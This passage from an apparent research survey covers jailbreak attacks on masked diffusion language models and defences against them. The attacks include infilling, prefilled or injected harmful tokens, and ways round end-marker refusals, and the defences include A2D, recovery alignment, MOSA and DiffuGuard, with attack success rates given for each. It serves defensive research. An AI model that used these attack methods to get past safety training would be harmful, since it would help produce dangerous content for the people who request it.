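| Bach and colleagues | The most confident ones | 128 | ΔE partly recovered after harmful tokens at step 1, but not at step 8 |
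| Singh | The most confident ones | 64 | Refusals returned when reopened, but rarely when compliant text replaced them |

Priming appears with both random and confidence-based remasking, so it does not depend on a single remasking rule. With one harmful token fixed in the draft, more than four-fifths of LLaDA's answers were not judged harmful, so the model could often write a safe answer around it. With 16 tokens fixed, it had almost lost that ability. These results contradict the assumption behind He and colleagues' bound that every step reduces the harm, whatever the draft already contains.

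The disappearing "Sure" is slightly puzzling given their left-to-right order. With 128 tokens and 32 steps, the sampler keeps about four tokens per step, so the first step should fix the opening of the answer. A "Sure" that disappeared after that step was presumably predicted for a position further along.

The remasking rule could affect which tokens are fixed early. A random rule can keep an unlikely "Sure" by chance. A confidence-based rule would normally remask it, but would keep it if a jailbreak had made it the most confident prediction. *DiffuGuard*, a defence covered later, reports a harmful bias in the standard confidence-based rule.

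Early mistakes should do more damage when there are fewer steps, because the sampler fixes more tokens at each step before the network can take any of them into account. If the number of fixed tokens matters more than the number of steps, one bad step out of 32 would do about as much damage as four out of 128. Based on Yamabe and Sakuma's figures, the attack success rate for LLaDA would then be around 44 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for one bad step out of 128. This is an extrapolation, and the four experiments can't test it because their attacks differ as well as their samplers.

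### Models that can revise their own tokens

If part of the problem is that kept tokens are permanent, a model that can change them might be safer. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes two ways to do this. LLaDA2.1 overwrites tokens. After each step, it scores every token in the answer again and replaces a token if a different one is now the most probable and its probability is high enough. ReMDM and PRISM turn tokens back into blanks. ReMDM chooses them at random, while PRISM uses a small trained component to pick out doubtful ones. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes ProSeCo, a single model trained both to fill blanks and to correct a completed draft.

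These methods are meant to fix errors that arise when a model fills several positions at once. They look for tokens that don't fit the surrounding text, not for harmful content. A stray "Sure" in a draft that otherwise refuses should be replaced, but there is no obvious reason for the model to change a "Sure" that begins a fluent harmful answer. Revision could even make the output less safe, if the draft contained so much harmful text that a correct refusal token looked like the error.

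The closest thing to a test is *Inception in DiffusionGemma*, a write-up of a two-day hackathon. DiffusionGemma can replace any token in the block it is working on. The participants inserted text into its drafts for 60 StrongREJECT requests, either keeping the text fixed or inserting it once and letting the model overwrite it. When the model could overwrite the text and it was only at the start, the model usually removed it, and the harm score was much lower than with fixed text. When the text was also in the middle and at the end, the score was much closer to that for fixed text. In some answers, the model replaced the inserted words with a refusal but still answered the harmful request.

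This fits the idea that revision removes an isolated token but not a consistent pattern. However, the evidence is weak, because the participants ran each request only once and picked their examples by hand, and two graders agreed on the order of the attacks but not on the scores. DiffusionGemma also differs from LLaDA in size, training and type of noise, so its behaviour can't be attributed to revision alone.

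A model that can revise tokens is not necessarily safer either. *The Tokens Strike Back* tested a safety method that revises tokens during denoising, and it made almost no difference on LLaDA. Infilling attacks succeeded on 78.7 per cent of requests without the method and 79.0 per cent with it. Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 58.7 per cent without it and 57.7 per cent with it.

No one appears to have tested whether LLaDA2.1, ReMDM, PRISM or ProSeCo recover from harmful tokens better than models whose tokens are permanent. Researchers could easily test this in a model whose revision step can be switched off, by repeating Yamabe and Sakuma's test with one, four and 16 harmful tokens, with revision on and off and the weights unchanged.

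## Training diffusion models to refuse in any order and at any step

A model that can revise its draft still has to replace harmful words with something safe, and ordinary refusal training gives it little practice at that. Several research groups have tried to provide this practice, with methods that differ mainly in the drafts the model trains on and in what it learns to write in the blanks.

### What whole refusals leave out

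Ordinary refusal training pairs each harmful request with a complete refusal, so it never trains a masked diffusion model on partially written harmful answers. Infilling and injected tokens both produce such answers.

Yamabe and Sakuma express the problem as an inequality. Let c be the request, h a harmful answer, and d a draft that already contains some of h's words. Then, in general,

p(h | c, d) > p(h | c, blank)

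Training from a blank answer lowers the probability that the model reaches h from a blank answer. The probability that it reaches h once some of h's tokens are in place is larger, and it can stay high. Suppose that, from a blank answer, the model has a 0.1 probability of choosing the first token it keeps and a 0.5 probability of then completing h, so it reaches h 5 per cent of the time. Training could cut the first probability to 0.001 and lower the total to 0.05 per cent, but an attacker who fixes that first token would still succeed half the time.

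Jeung and colleagues measured the gap by giving LLaDA additional standard refusal training. Its rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 14.6 to 5.0 per cent, but the success rate of infilling attacks fell only from 82.9 to 79.6 per cent. On Dream, infilling attacks succeeded about as often after the training (85.4 per cent) as before (84.4 per cent).

Preference training covers more of the missing drafts. To estimate the probability of a rejected answer, it randomly masks words in that answer, so the model trains on partly harmful drafts and learns to make the masked words less likely. This may be why it protected LLaDA against prefilling much better than ordinary refusal training did. But the loss doesn't teach the model what to write in the gaps instead, and infilling still succeeded on nearly half of requests.

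### Moving the refusal to the middle

Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, kept the blank starting draft and moved the refusal to the middle of the answer. They argue that diffusion models give defenders an advantage that autoregressive models don't. Attackers and defenders of an autoregressive model both try to control the opening words, but in a diffusion model, they say, the middle of the answer matters more for safety. Defenders can train the middle directly, while attackers who can only write prompts have little influence over it.

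They base this on three experiments with LLaDA. In the first, they fixed a short phrase at the start of the answer or at the 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. The later the phrase came, the more harmful the answers were. The model often agreed and then refused when the phrase was at the start, but when it was in the middle, the model sometimes opened with a refusal and then returned to the harmful request.

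The second experiment used GCG to search for prompts that would make a chosen phrase appear at a chosen position. This worked for 33 per cent of requests when the target position was the first token and 2 per cent when it was the thirtieth. The third experiment tracked the order in which LLaDA filled in its answers, which was close to left to right for both harmful and harmless requests. Xie and colleagues think this order explains why prompts have so little control over the middle of an answer. They saw the same order in Dream and MMaDA.

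The first experiment changed the phrase as well as its position. The phrases at the start expressed agreement, while those in the middle introduced a further step, which implies that the model has already begun to comply. *Beyond Token Positions* used one phrase of agreement throughout and found the opposite pattern. LLaDA gave harmful answers to 93.9 per cent of requests when the phrase was at the start, 51.1 per cent when it was a quarter of the way through, and 29.7 per cent when it was three-quarters of the way through. For Dream, the rate fell from 74.1 to 5.1 per cent. A phrase may do the most damage where it would naturally occur, rather than in the middle specifically.

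The GCG result also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Xie and colleagues draw. An attacker rarely needs a particular phrase to appear at the thirtieth token. The nested tasks described earlier produced harmful answers through chat alone, without controlling the position of any word.

Their training method, middle-token safety alignment (MOSA), rewards the model for making a refusal likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. At each training step, it picks one safe sentence s⁺ and one harmful continuation s⁻, tries each at every position k in that window, and computes

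R = maxₖ log p(s⁺ at k) − maxₖ log p(s⁻ at k)

The reward is high when the refusal, at its best position, is much more probable than the harmful text at its best position. Each safe sentence includes an end marker, so an answer that starts out harmful should still stop early. A penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions. Training used 3,000 harmful questions and took about twelve minutes on two graphics processors.

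Xie and colleagues tested MOSA on LLaDA against eight attacks that need only chat access. On AdvBench, these attacks succeeded on 65 to 80 per cent of requests with the original model and 4 to 14 per cent after MOSA. They succeeded on 22 to 36 per cent with a control model that had the same training aimed at the opening tokens. The position of the refusal therefore mattered, but most of the improvement came from training that the two models shared. Xie and colleagues attribute the control's gains to the training questions, many of which other researchers had already disguised using known jailbreaks.

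The claimed advantage disappears when an attacker can fix text anywhere in the answer. Yamabe and Sakuma applied MOSA to LLaDA using different training data, and infilling still succeeded on 86.7 per cent of JailbreakBench requests, down from 92.0. Injecting harmful tokens at step 16 of 128 succeeded on 79.7 per cent, down from 88.7. MOSA always trains from a blank answer, so the refusal it teaches may not fit when the user has filled the middle with other words. PAIR, which can't fix any text, still succeeded on 27.3 per cent of requests, so the low success rates of prompt attacks against MOSA may depend on its original training questions.

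### An end marker in every blank

Jeung and colleagues developed A2D (any-order, any-step defence), which masks a random share of the tokens in a complete harmful answer and trains the model to put an end-of-text marker in every blank. The share ranges from almost none to the whole answer, so the training covers every stage of denoising.

The weather model from earlier sections shows the difference, with forecasts representing harmful content. Each example below is a response to a request for tomorrow's weather, with two of its six tokens hidden.

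| | Ordinary refusal training | A2D |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Sorry, I can't predict the weather | Tomorrow will be sunny and warm |
| Draft the model sees | Sorry, ▢ can't ▢ the weather | Tomorrow ▢ be ▢ and warm |
| Correct predictions | "I", "predict" | End marker, end marker |

Suppose the model already gives "I" a probability of 0.98 and "predict" 0.7. The loss on the first example is −log 0.98 − log 0.7, or about 0.4, so the weights hardly change. On the second example, the model expects "will" and "sunny", and gives the end marker probabilities of only 0.001 and 0.01. The loss is about 11.5, and training pushes hard towards ending the answer. (These figures leave out the scaling for the share of tokens masked.)

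After enough such examples, the model should fill both gaps in the half-written form "Tomorrow will be ▢ with a high of ▢ degrees" with end markers. The software then removes the markers, so the user gets the form back with its gaps empty. End markers fit gaps of any size, including those too short for a sentence of apology.

A2D also needs safe examples, or the model would learn to end every answer. These include ordinary replies to harmless requests and safe replies to harmful ones, and the model learns to restore their hidden words as usual. Jeung and colleagues describe the result as a built-in classifier. If q is the model's estimate of the probability that draft d is harmful, and g is its ordinary prediction for a blank, then roughly

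p(end marker | d) ≈ q  and  p(w | d) ≈ (1 − q) · g(w | d)

for any other token w. With q at 0.9, a word that would normally have a probability of 0.6 drops to 0.06, and the end marker wins easily.

The training algorithm applies the harmful label to a whole answer, so even the harmless word "will" gets an end marker in the example. The model therefore learns whether a draft belongs to a harmful answer, without having to decide which words cause the harm.

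The training data came from BeaverTails, a public collection of requests with safe and unsafe answers. The main text gives the size as 30,000 examples, but the appendix lists 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 160 HarmBench requests.

| Model and further training | Plain request | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefilling | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
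| LLaDA, none | 14.6 | 77.5 | 56.5 | 69.6 | 82.9 |
| LLaDA, ordinary refusals | 5.0 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| LLaDA, preferences | 2.5 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 9.0 | 45.0 |
| LLaDA, A2D | 2.1 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Dream, none | 0.2 | 11.0 | 41.5 | 64.0 | 84.4 |
| Dream, ordinary refusals | 0.0 | 31.9 | 30.2 | 34.4 | 85.4 |
| Dream, preferences | 0.0 | 4.0 | 28.5 | 12.7 | 68.1 |
| Dream, A2D | 0.0 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

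A2D almost eliminated successful infilling attacks. In a harder test, where the attacker supplied a harmful answer with only one sentence missing, the success rate was close to zero on all three models tested (LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream). The same attack succeeded against Dream more than 60 per cent of the time after each of the other kinds of training. A2D was less effective against PAIR and ReNeLLM, which disguise the request, because the model ends a draft only if it detects that the draft is harmful.

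The order of generation made little difference to the infilling attack. Jeung and colleagues tried five orders, including left to right, right to left and random, and the attack succeeded on at most 3.8 per cent of requests with any A2D model. Order mattered more for PAIR, which succeeded against LLaDA with A2D on 8.8 per cent of requests when the model wrote from right to left and 22.5 per cent when it wrote from left to right.

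They also repeated their comparison of the trained and base models' predictions across harmful answers. After A2D training, the predictions differed greatly throughout the answer, whereas LLaDA-1.5's original training had mainly changed predictions for the first few tokens.

The defence also worked without the end marker. When Jeung and colleagues replaced it with a common word, a rare word or an unused symbol, infilling attacks on LLaDA succeeded between 1.9 and 3.1 per cent of the time. But scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were between 55 and 61 with the substitutes, compared with 63 with the end marker. Diffusion models already use end markers to pad short answers, so using them for refusals probably interferes less with ordinary writing than the substitutes do.

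### What A2D costs, and what it leaves open

The training had little effect on the models' general abilities. On LLaDA, average scores went from 66.6 to 66.2 for general knowledge and reasoning, from 41.4 to 40.6 for mathematics and science, and from 32.6 to 35.0 for coding. Each training step took as much computation as a step of ordinary refusal training and a third as much as a step of preference training.

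The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. A2D models answered every request in XSTest, a set of harmless questions worded to sound dangerous. Jeung and colleagues also tested 70 long prompts of a similar kind from OR-Bench. LLaDA answered 55.7 per cent of them before A2D and 47.1 per cent afterwards, which is six fewer prompts, while LLaDA-1.5 answered six more after A2D. With so few prompts, neither change means much, but the perfect XSTest score doesn't prove that A2D models never refuse harmless requests. Ordinary refusal training lowered LLaDA's rate on the long prompts much further, to 25.7 per cent.

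The end marker can also save time. Before the model writes anything, the software can check the probability of an end marker in the first blank and stop if it exceeds a threshold. It checks only the first blank because short harmless answers also have end markers in later ones. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 refused AdvBench requests six times faster and wrongly refused 1.6 per cent of XSTest questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster, but wrong refusals rose modestly. These speeds are for requests that the model detects as harmful from the start. Jeung and colleagues also give examples of answers that turn harmful partway through, in which the end marker's probability rises and generation stops, but they don't report comparable speeds for these.

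They tested two attacks aimed at the marker itself. One asked for the longest possible answer, and the other told the model not to end its answer. Adding them to ReNeLLM lowered its success rate on LLaDA from 17.5 per cent to 13.1 and 12.5 respectively. But many infilling attackers run the model themselves, so they could stop the sampler from choosing the marker at all. In the formula above, the remaining words keep the same proportions as in g, so the ordinary, possibly harmful prediction would return. Jeung and colleagues argue that the effect doesn't depend on one token's score, but tests that use only prompts can't establish that.

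### Learning to recover from a harmful draft

Yamabe and Sakuma don't tell the model what to write in the blanks. Their method, recovery alignment, starts it from a partly harmful draft, lets it finish the answer, and rewards it if the result is safe and useful. In symbols, it maximises the average of

R(c, y), with d = mask(h) and y drawn from p(· | c, d)

Here mask(h) keeps a few random tokens of a harmful answer and hides the rest, y is the answer the model completes from that draft, and R is the score from an existing reward model. For each draft, the model writes six answers, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Calculating an answer's probability through every denoising step would take too much compute, so the update approximates it with the model's first prediction from the draft.

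The number of harmful tokens rises steadily during training. If the maximum were 32, for example, there would be almost none at the start and about 16 halfway through. This gradual increase worked better than choosing the number at random each time. Starting at the maximum was worst, because the model rarely produced a safe answer to learn from. When the maximum was too high, the model learned to earn rewards with meaningless text.

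The data again came from BeaverTails. Yamabe and Sakuma first trained on harmful pairs only, but the model refused too much, so they added harmless pairs. Training took about 16 hours on four H100 processors, far longer than MOSA took.

They also ran the same training with every answer starting blank. The reward and learning method stayed the same, so any difference in results should come from the starting drafts. The table shows the percentage of LLaDA's JailbreakBench answers that GPT-4o judged harmful.

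| Attack | Before | Trained from blank answers | Trained from harmful drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Harmful tokens at step 4 | 44.0 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Harmful tokens at step 16 | 88.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| Harmful tokens at step 32 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 67.3 | 40.7 | 1.0 |
| Infilling | 92.0 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| GCG with first-step prediction | 58.0 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
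| PAIR | 44.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| Crescendo | 81.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

The two trained models are almost equally safe on plain requests, but only the one trained on harmful drafts can usually recover from them. This is the best evidence that much of the weakness comes from a lack of training on such drafts.

The practice also helped against some attacks that don't alter the draft, such as PAIR and Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a model that misses the harm in a disguised prompt can notice it once harmful words appear in the draft. Against ReNeLLM, however, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result.

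Recovery depends on how much of the draft is already harmful. When 32 of 128 tokens were already harmful, the trained model still failed half the time. In shorter answers, fewer harmful tokens were enough to make it fail. Recovery also depends on the starting model. MMaDA, which initially had little refusal training, still gave harmful answers to 70.0 per cent of infilling requests after recovery training.

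The infilling rate of 35.7 per cent also depends on the judge. Llama-Guard-3 rated 11.7 per cent of the same model's infilling answers harmful, and keyword scoring put the figure at 19.3 per cent. All three methods scored the original LLaDA between 83 and 92 per cent, so the improvement is large by all three measures.

Average scores on eleven tests of ordinary ability barely changed, from 52.2 to 52.6 for LLaDA. But LLaDA's score fell from 22.0 to 17.1 per cent on HumanEval, a coding test, and rose from 47.6 to 53.4 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

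### Teaching a standard refusal, or keeping one sooner

Wen and colleagues tried a defence against their own infilling attack, which they call refusal-aware denoising. They trained the model to write a standard refusal when given a harmful prompt with blanks in it, instead of completing the text. This adds the drafts that ordinary refusal training lacks, but a fixed sentence is harder to fit into short gaps than an end marker. They present the method as only an initial step.

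*Beyond Token Positions* examines when a refusal has to appear, without changing the model's weights. Its experiments fixed a refusal in the draft before denoising began. With the refusal at the start, the rate of harmful answers from LLaDA's base model, which has had no safety training, fell from 86.3 to 7.7 per cent. With the refusal three-quarters of the way through the answer, the rate still fell to 41.9 per cent. Timing also mattered. When the sampler kept a single refusal word at a chosen step, the base models became safer if the step was very early, but the benefit had mostly gone after step 8. The paper calls this dependence on the first few steps shallow-step alignment.

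When a model gives an unsafe answer, refusal words are often among its early predictions but lose probability before the sampler keeps them. Refusal-aware early commitment changes the sampler to address this. During the early steps, it adds up the probabilities of refusal words at each blank near the start of the answer. If, for three steps in a row, the total is high enough and clearly above the total for words of agreement, the sampler keeps the most likely refusal word. One of the model's top predictions must also be a refusal word, so the rule can only strengthen a refusal the model already predicts.

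The rule, which needs no training, modestly reduced successful infilling on HarmBench, from 40.5 to 34.0 per cent with LLaDA and from 26.5 to 12.8 per cent with Dream. Scores on a mathematics test and a news-classification test fell by at most half a point.

The rates can't be compared with those for A2D or recovery alignment, because the infilling attack is much weaker in some papers' tests than in others'. With the unmodified LLaDA on JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 8 per cent of requests in *Beyond Token Positions* and on 83 per cent in Yamabe and Sakuma's tests. Both used Llama-Guard-3 as the judge, so the difference must come from something else, such as the fixed text or the sampler's settings.

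### How the methods compare

The table shows results for LLaDA where a paper covers several models. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Method | What training supervises | Attacks tested | Ordinary ability | Over-refusal | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSA | A refusal in tokens 20–60, starting from a blank answer | Eight prompt-only attacks | GSM8K 69.8 → 68.3; HumanEval 32.8 → 30.4 | – | Prompt attacks aimed at the middle: 4–5% success |
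| A2D | End markers in the blanks of harmful answers | Prefilling, infilling, PAIR, ReNeLLM | General 66.6 → 66.2; coding 32.6 → 35.0 | None on XSTest; six more of 70 long prompts refused | Prompts discouraging an end marker: 13% success |
| Recovery alignment | The safety and usefulness of answers finished from harmful drafts | Injected tokens, infilling, GCG, PAIR, ReNeLLM, Crescendo | Eleven-test average 52.2 → 52.6; HumanEval 22.0 → 17.1 | Harmless pairs added to limit it | GCG using the trained weights: 11% success |
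| Early commitment | Nothing; changes the sampler | Plain requests, infilling | GSM8K 54.7 → 54.4 | – | – |

A2D has the best results against infilling. On JailbreakBench, it cut the attack success rate on LLaDA from 87.5 to 1.3 per cent, while recovery alignment cut it from 92.0 to 35.7. The starting rates are close enough to make the difference persuasive, although the answer lengths differed and neither paper tested the other's method. A2D probably does better because a model trained with it can always fill a gap with something safe, whereas a model trained to recover must produce words that fit the surrounding text, which may leave it no good choice.

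Researchers have tested recovery alignment against more kinds of interference with the draft than A2D, including harmful tokens injected at different steps. Its reward also favours useful answers, so it could in principle teach a model to explain a refusal or offer a safe alternative, whereas A2D often stops without doing either. An empty gap may be enough in a hosted editing tool, but users of a chat service would probably want to know why the answer ended.

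None of the adapted attacks was very demanding. The attacks on MOSA and A2D used only prompts, although an infilling attacker can do much more. GCG used the model's weights after recovery training, but it targeted the first denoising step and did not optimize against recovery at later steps. A stronger test would let the attacker choose the fixed text by trial and error against the trained model.

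### What carries over from left-to-right models

The central idea of A2D and recovery alignment comes from work on autoregressive models. Qi and colleagues made Llama-2 much harder to jailbreak with prefilled text by training it to refuse partway through a harmful answer. For both autoregressive and diffusion models, safety training has to include examples where the response already contains harmful text.

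Diffusion models need a different choice of training drafts. An autoregressive answer of 128 tokens has only 128 possible unfinished states, one for each number of tokens already written. A diffusion model can have any combination of positions filled, which gives 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) patterns. No training set can cover them all, so A2D and recovery alignment draw patterns at random and rely on the model to generalise. Random patterns scatter the visible words, whereas an infilling attacker usually fixes whole phrases. A2D generalised well to such phrases, and recovery alignment less completely.

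The refusal also needs a different form, because during infilling it may have to fit between two fixed passages. A2D solves this with end markers.

A2D's training target also works on autoregressive models. Jeung and colleagues trained two of them, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, to end the answer straight after harmful text. Prefilling had succeeded on 47.5 per cent of requests with Qwen-2.5 and 46.3 per cent with Llama-3.1, but after the training it stopped working on both. PAIR still worked, though its success rate fell from 11.9 to 11.3 per cent with Qwen-2.5 and from 42.5 to 29.4 per cent with Llama-3.1. As with diffusion models, the training did more against fixed text than against disguised requests.

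Answer length also matters for diffusion models, because their input includes the number of blanks to fill. Yamabe and Sakuma found that the original LLaDA gave more harmful answers to plain requests when it had 512 blanks to fill, which fits the earlier suggestion that a long row of blanks makes the model more likely to give a full answer. Refusal training therefore needs to cover long answers as well as partly filled ones.

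Deliberately harmful fine-tuning still worked on Llama-2 after Qi and colleagues' deeper training. Xie, Jeung, Yamabe and their colleagues did not try it on their diffusion models. An attacker wouldn't need to fine-tune the open models they used, because the original weights are still available to download. The new training is more useful to a company that hosts a diffusion model and lets users fill in blanks without giving them the weights.

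## Defences that act while a diffusion model is generating

A company that hosts a diffusion model can also protect it without retraining, by checking the text or changing the sampler. Many of these methods were developed for autoregressive models, and whether they work on diffusion models depends on what they assume about how a model generates text.

### What the older defences assume

Filters on the finished text depend very little on how the model generates it, because they run only after the answer is complete. The usual filter is a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. A guard model can itself be a diffusion model. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA to reconstruct text given a safe or unsafe label, and the resulting guard had the best average rank across seven safety benchmarks.

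Safety reminders depend on how the model uses its instructions. Self-reminder, for example, adds a request to behave responsibly before the user's prompt.

Token-by-token defences rely on left-to-right order. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a guardrail that evaluates each new token using the request and the preceding tokens, and *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the model's activations from token to token. A masked diffusion model can fill positions in any order, so these defences would need a new definition of what has been generated so far, such as the blocks already finished.

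Wen and colleagues tested their infilling attack on three diffusion models protected by Self-reminder or by Robust Prompt Optimization, which adds optimised protective text to the prompt. Neither defence reduced the attack's success significantly. The same was true of Self-reminder in later tests from *DiffuGuard*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park's *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), and Lee and Han's *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The figures are attack success rates on LLaDA, in per cent.

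| Attack | Test | Requests | No defence | Self-reminder | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling | *DiffuGuard* | AdvBench | 98.7 | 97.5 | 90.2 |
| Infilling | Lee and Han | JailbreakBench | 85.5 | 88.4 | – |
| Infilling | Yusuf and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 59.5 | 60.8 | 12.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | *DiffuGuard* | AdvBench | 93.7 | 30.6 | 86.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | Yusuf and colleagues | WildJailbreak | 45.6 | 15.6 | 41.3 |

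The reminder did nothing against infilling but cut the success of Zhang and colleagues' attack by about two-thirds, probably because that attack fixes only a few connecting phrases, so a model more inclined to refuse can still do so. But when Lee and Han placed a long role-play text before the request, adding the reminder raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 32.7 to 63.7 per cent.

The two papers report different results for perplexity filters, probably because they set different thresholds. Yusuf and colleagues' filter stopped most infilling prompts and barely affected prompts without blanks, so it did not block everything, which is what Wen and colleagues had feared would happen. A filter this strict might still reject harmless forms.

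### DiffuGuard: changing which tokens survive

Li, Nie and colleagues built DiffuGuard after studying how LLaDA's sampler discards refusals. Given a jailbreak prompt, the network often assigned high probability to both refusal words and compliant words at different positions in the same step. The standard sampling rule keeps the tokens with the highest confidence, so it can remask a "Sorry" that scores slightly below a "Here".

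To test this, they made the sampler choose at random. The paper reports a harmful bias of about 10.3 per cent for the standard rule on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful prompts. But its ablation table shows a smaller effect for the same model and collection, with attack success falling from 24.0 to 20.7 per cent. Random choice also cut LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 74.7 to 63.9 per cent.

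They also found that fixing "Sorry" as the first word helped more the earlier they did it in a 64-step run, which matches the evidence on priming.

DiffuGuard's first component therefore adds randomness early and removes it later. At step n of N, it ranks each prediction by

(1 − αₙ) · confidence + αₙ · R, with αₙ = α₀ · (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))

where R is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose "Here" has a confidence of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.8. With α at 0.3, "Sorry" ranks higher about 29 per cent of the time. Halfway through, when α has fallen to 0.15, the figure is about 9 per cent, and at the last step it is zero.

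The second component audits the answer and repairs it:

1. The software runs the network once on the harmful request alone, without the attacker's template, and averages the activations.
2. It does the same for the full prompt at the first denoising step, and measures the difference as one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it remasks a random share of the first block once the model has finished it.
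4. The model fills those positions again, but the sampler forbids the token that was there before.

This assumes that the software can separate the request from the template. That is easy with Wen and colleagues' attack, which leaves the request intact, but a prompt that disguises the request has no clean version to compare it with. As defined, the audit also measures how far the template changes the model's first reaction, not how harmful the finished block is, and a harmless template could change that reaction too. Forbidding the old token doesn't guarantee that its replacement will be safe.

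Across four models and six attacks, DiffuGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 47.9 to 27.8 per cent. The 14.7 per cent in the abstract is for DiffuGuard combined with Self-reminder. Almost all of the protection against infilling came from audit and repair. On LLaDA, the infilling attack succeeded on 51.9 per cent of requests with both components and 98.1 per cent with the randomness alone. GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.0 points on LLaDA and 1.1 on Dream, and Li and colleagues describe the loss of speed as negligible.

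Other researchers have since tested DiffuGuard against infilling, with very different results. The figures are again success rates in per cent.

| Test | LLaDA, before | LLaDA, after | Dream, before | Dream, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiffuGuard* | 98.7 | 51.9 | 99.2 | 6.9 |
| Yusuf and colleagues | 59.5 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 6.4 |
| Lee and Han | 85.5 | 76.5 | 35.8 | 56.7 |
| *The Tokens Strike Back*, HarmBench classifier | – | – | 82.0 | 33.3 |
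| *The Tokens Strike Back*, Llama-Guard-3 | – | – | 80.7 | 84.0 |

The last two rows show two judges' scores for the same answers. DiffuGuard cut the attack's success by more than half according to one judge and did not reduce it according to the other. Much of the text may have been too damaged to judge. Its perplexity under GPT-2, a rough measure of how unnatural text is, rose from 11 to 537. Lee and Han found that 90.5 per cent of Dream's answers were broken, meaning empty, repetitive or full of stray symbols. Llama-Guard-4 still rated 60 per cent harmful, so at least half of the answers were both broken and rated harmful. Lee and Han may have used settings that don't suit Dream, but two independent tests found the same kind of damage.

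The repair also gains much of its effect by overwriting words the attacker fixed. When *The Tokens Strike Back* restricted it to positions that had started blank, infilling succeeded on 69.3 per cent of requests by HarmBench's classifier, compared with 33.3 per cent for full repair, though the two versions also used different audit thresholds. An editing tool that must preserve the user's words could use only the weaker, restricted version. Under infilling, full repair needed 49 per cent more passes through the network, and the restricted version needed 6 per cent more.

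### The Safety-Aware Denoiser: subtracting unsafe text

Yusuf and colleagues change the probabilities themselves. Let p be the model's distribution over words for one blank, given the current draft. Suppose it mixes a distribution s from safe texts with a distribution u from unsafe ones, and that the draft belongs to an unsafe text with probability π. Then p = (1 − π)s + πu, and rearranging gives

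s = p + β(p − u), with β = π/(1 − π)

If a word has a probability of 0.5 under the model and 0.8 in unsafe texts, and π is 0.2, then β is 0.25 and the corrected probability is 0.5 + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.425. The correction grows as the draft looks more unsafe.

The identity is exact, but neither u nor β is available in practice. Yusuf and colleagues estimate u from 500 to 1,000 examples of text to avoid, giving more weight to those that resemble the draft. Computing β exactly would require comparing the draft with nearly all the safe training data at every step, so they replace it with the draft's average resemblance to the unsafe examples, multiplied by a tuned constant. They apply the correction to log-probabilities, which keeps the result a valid distribution. In the jailbreak tests, they apply it only in roughly the first 30 per cent of steps.

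The method relies on the unsafe examples covering what an attacker will ask for. It also builds u one position at a time, from the examples' tokens at that position. An example with a harmful phrase starting at the tenth token therefore provides no direct information about the same phrase starting at the eleventh. The abstract describes steering towards "provably safe regions", but Yusuf and colleagues later say the practical method is "not a safety certificate".

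They took the unsafe examples from HarmBench and tested on WildJailbreak. Each cell gives the percentage without the method, then with it.

| Model | Harmful, prompt as written | Harmful, infilling | Harmful, Zhang and colleagues' attack | Refusals, prompt as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 4.6 → 4.2 | 59.5 → 57.4 | 45.6 → 29.6 | 87.4 → 6.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 5.2 → 3.2 | 64.3 → 62.8 | 43.6 → 29.0 | 83.0 → 6.0 |
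| Dream | 0.4 → 0.4 | 61.7 → 54.8 | 15.4 → 14.8 | 83.2 → 40.7 |

These are the best results among the settings tested, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The method helped the LLaDA models against Zhang and colleagues' attack but did little against infilling, where it can't change the words the attacker has fixed.

In the last column, LLaDA almost stopped refusing, yet it gave no more harmful answers than before. About four-fifths of its answers must have changed from refusals into responses the judges considered neither refusals nor harmful. Yusuf and colleagues warn that their judges may be sensitive to style, so people would need to read these answers before calling the change an improvement.

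The method adds no passes through the network, but it affects ordinary writing. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, it lowered the rate of unsafe continuations from LLaDA's base model from 38.6 to 32.4 per cent, but raised the perplexity of harmless continuations from 17.5 to 30.0. Applying the correction only at positions where the model's activations look harmful, which the paper also proposes, lowered that rate to 29.4 per cent, with a perplexity of 18.4. Generating eight answers and keeping the safest lowered it further, to 19.0 per cent, but took eight times as many passes.

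### Adaptive steering and remasking

Lee and Han's defence changes the model's activations and can also restart generation. They average LLaDA's activations over harmful answers and over refusals, and use the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. At each step, a gate between 0 and 1 measures how harmful the current activations look, and the defence shifts the activations at the blank positions towards safety in proportion. Bosco and Srinivasan's defence for Mamba and other recurrent models, covered in a later section, uses a similar shift.

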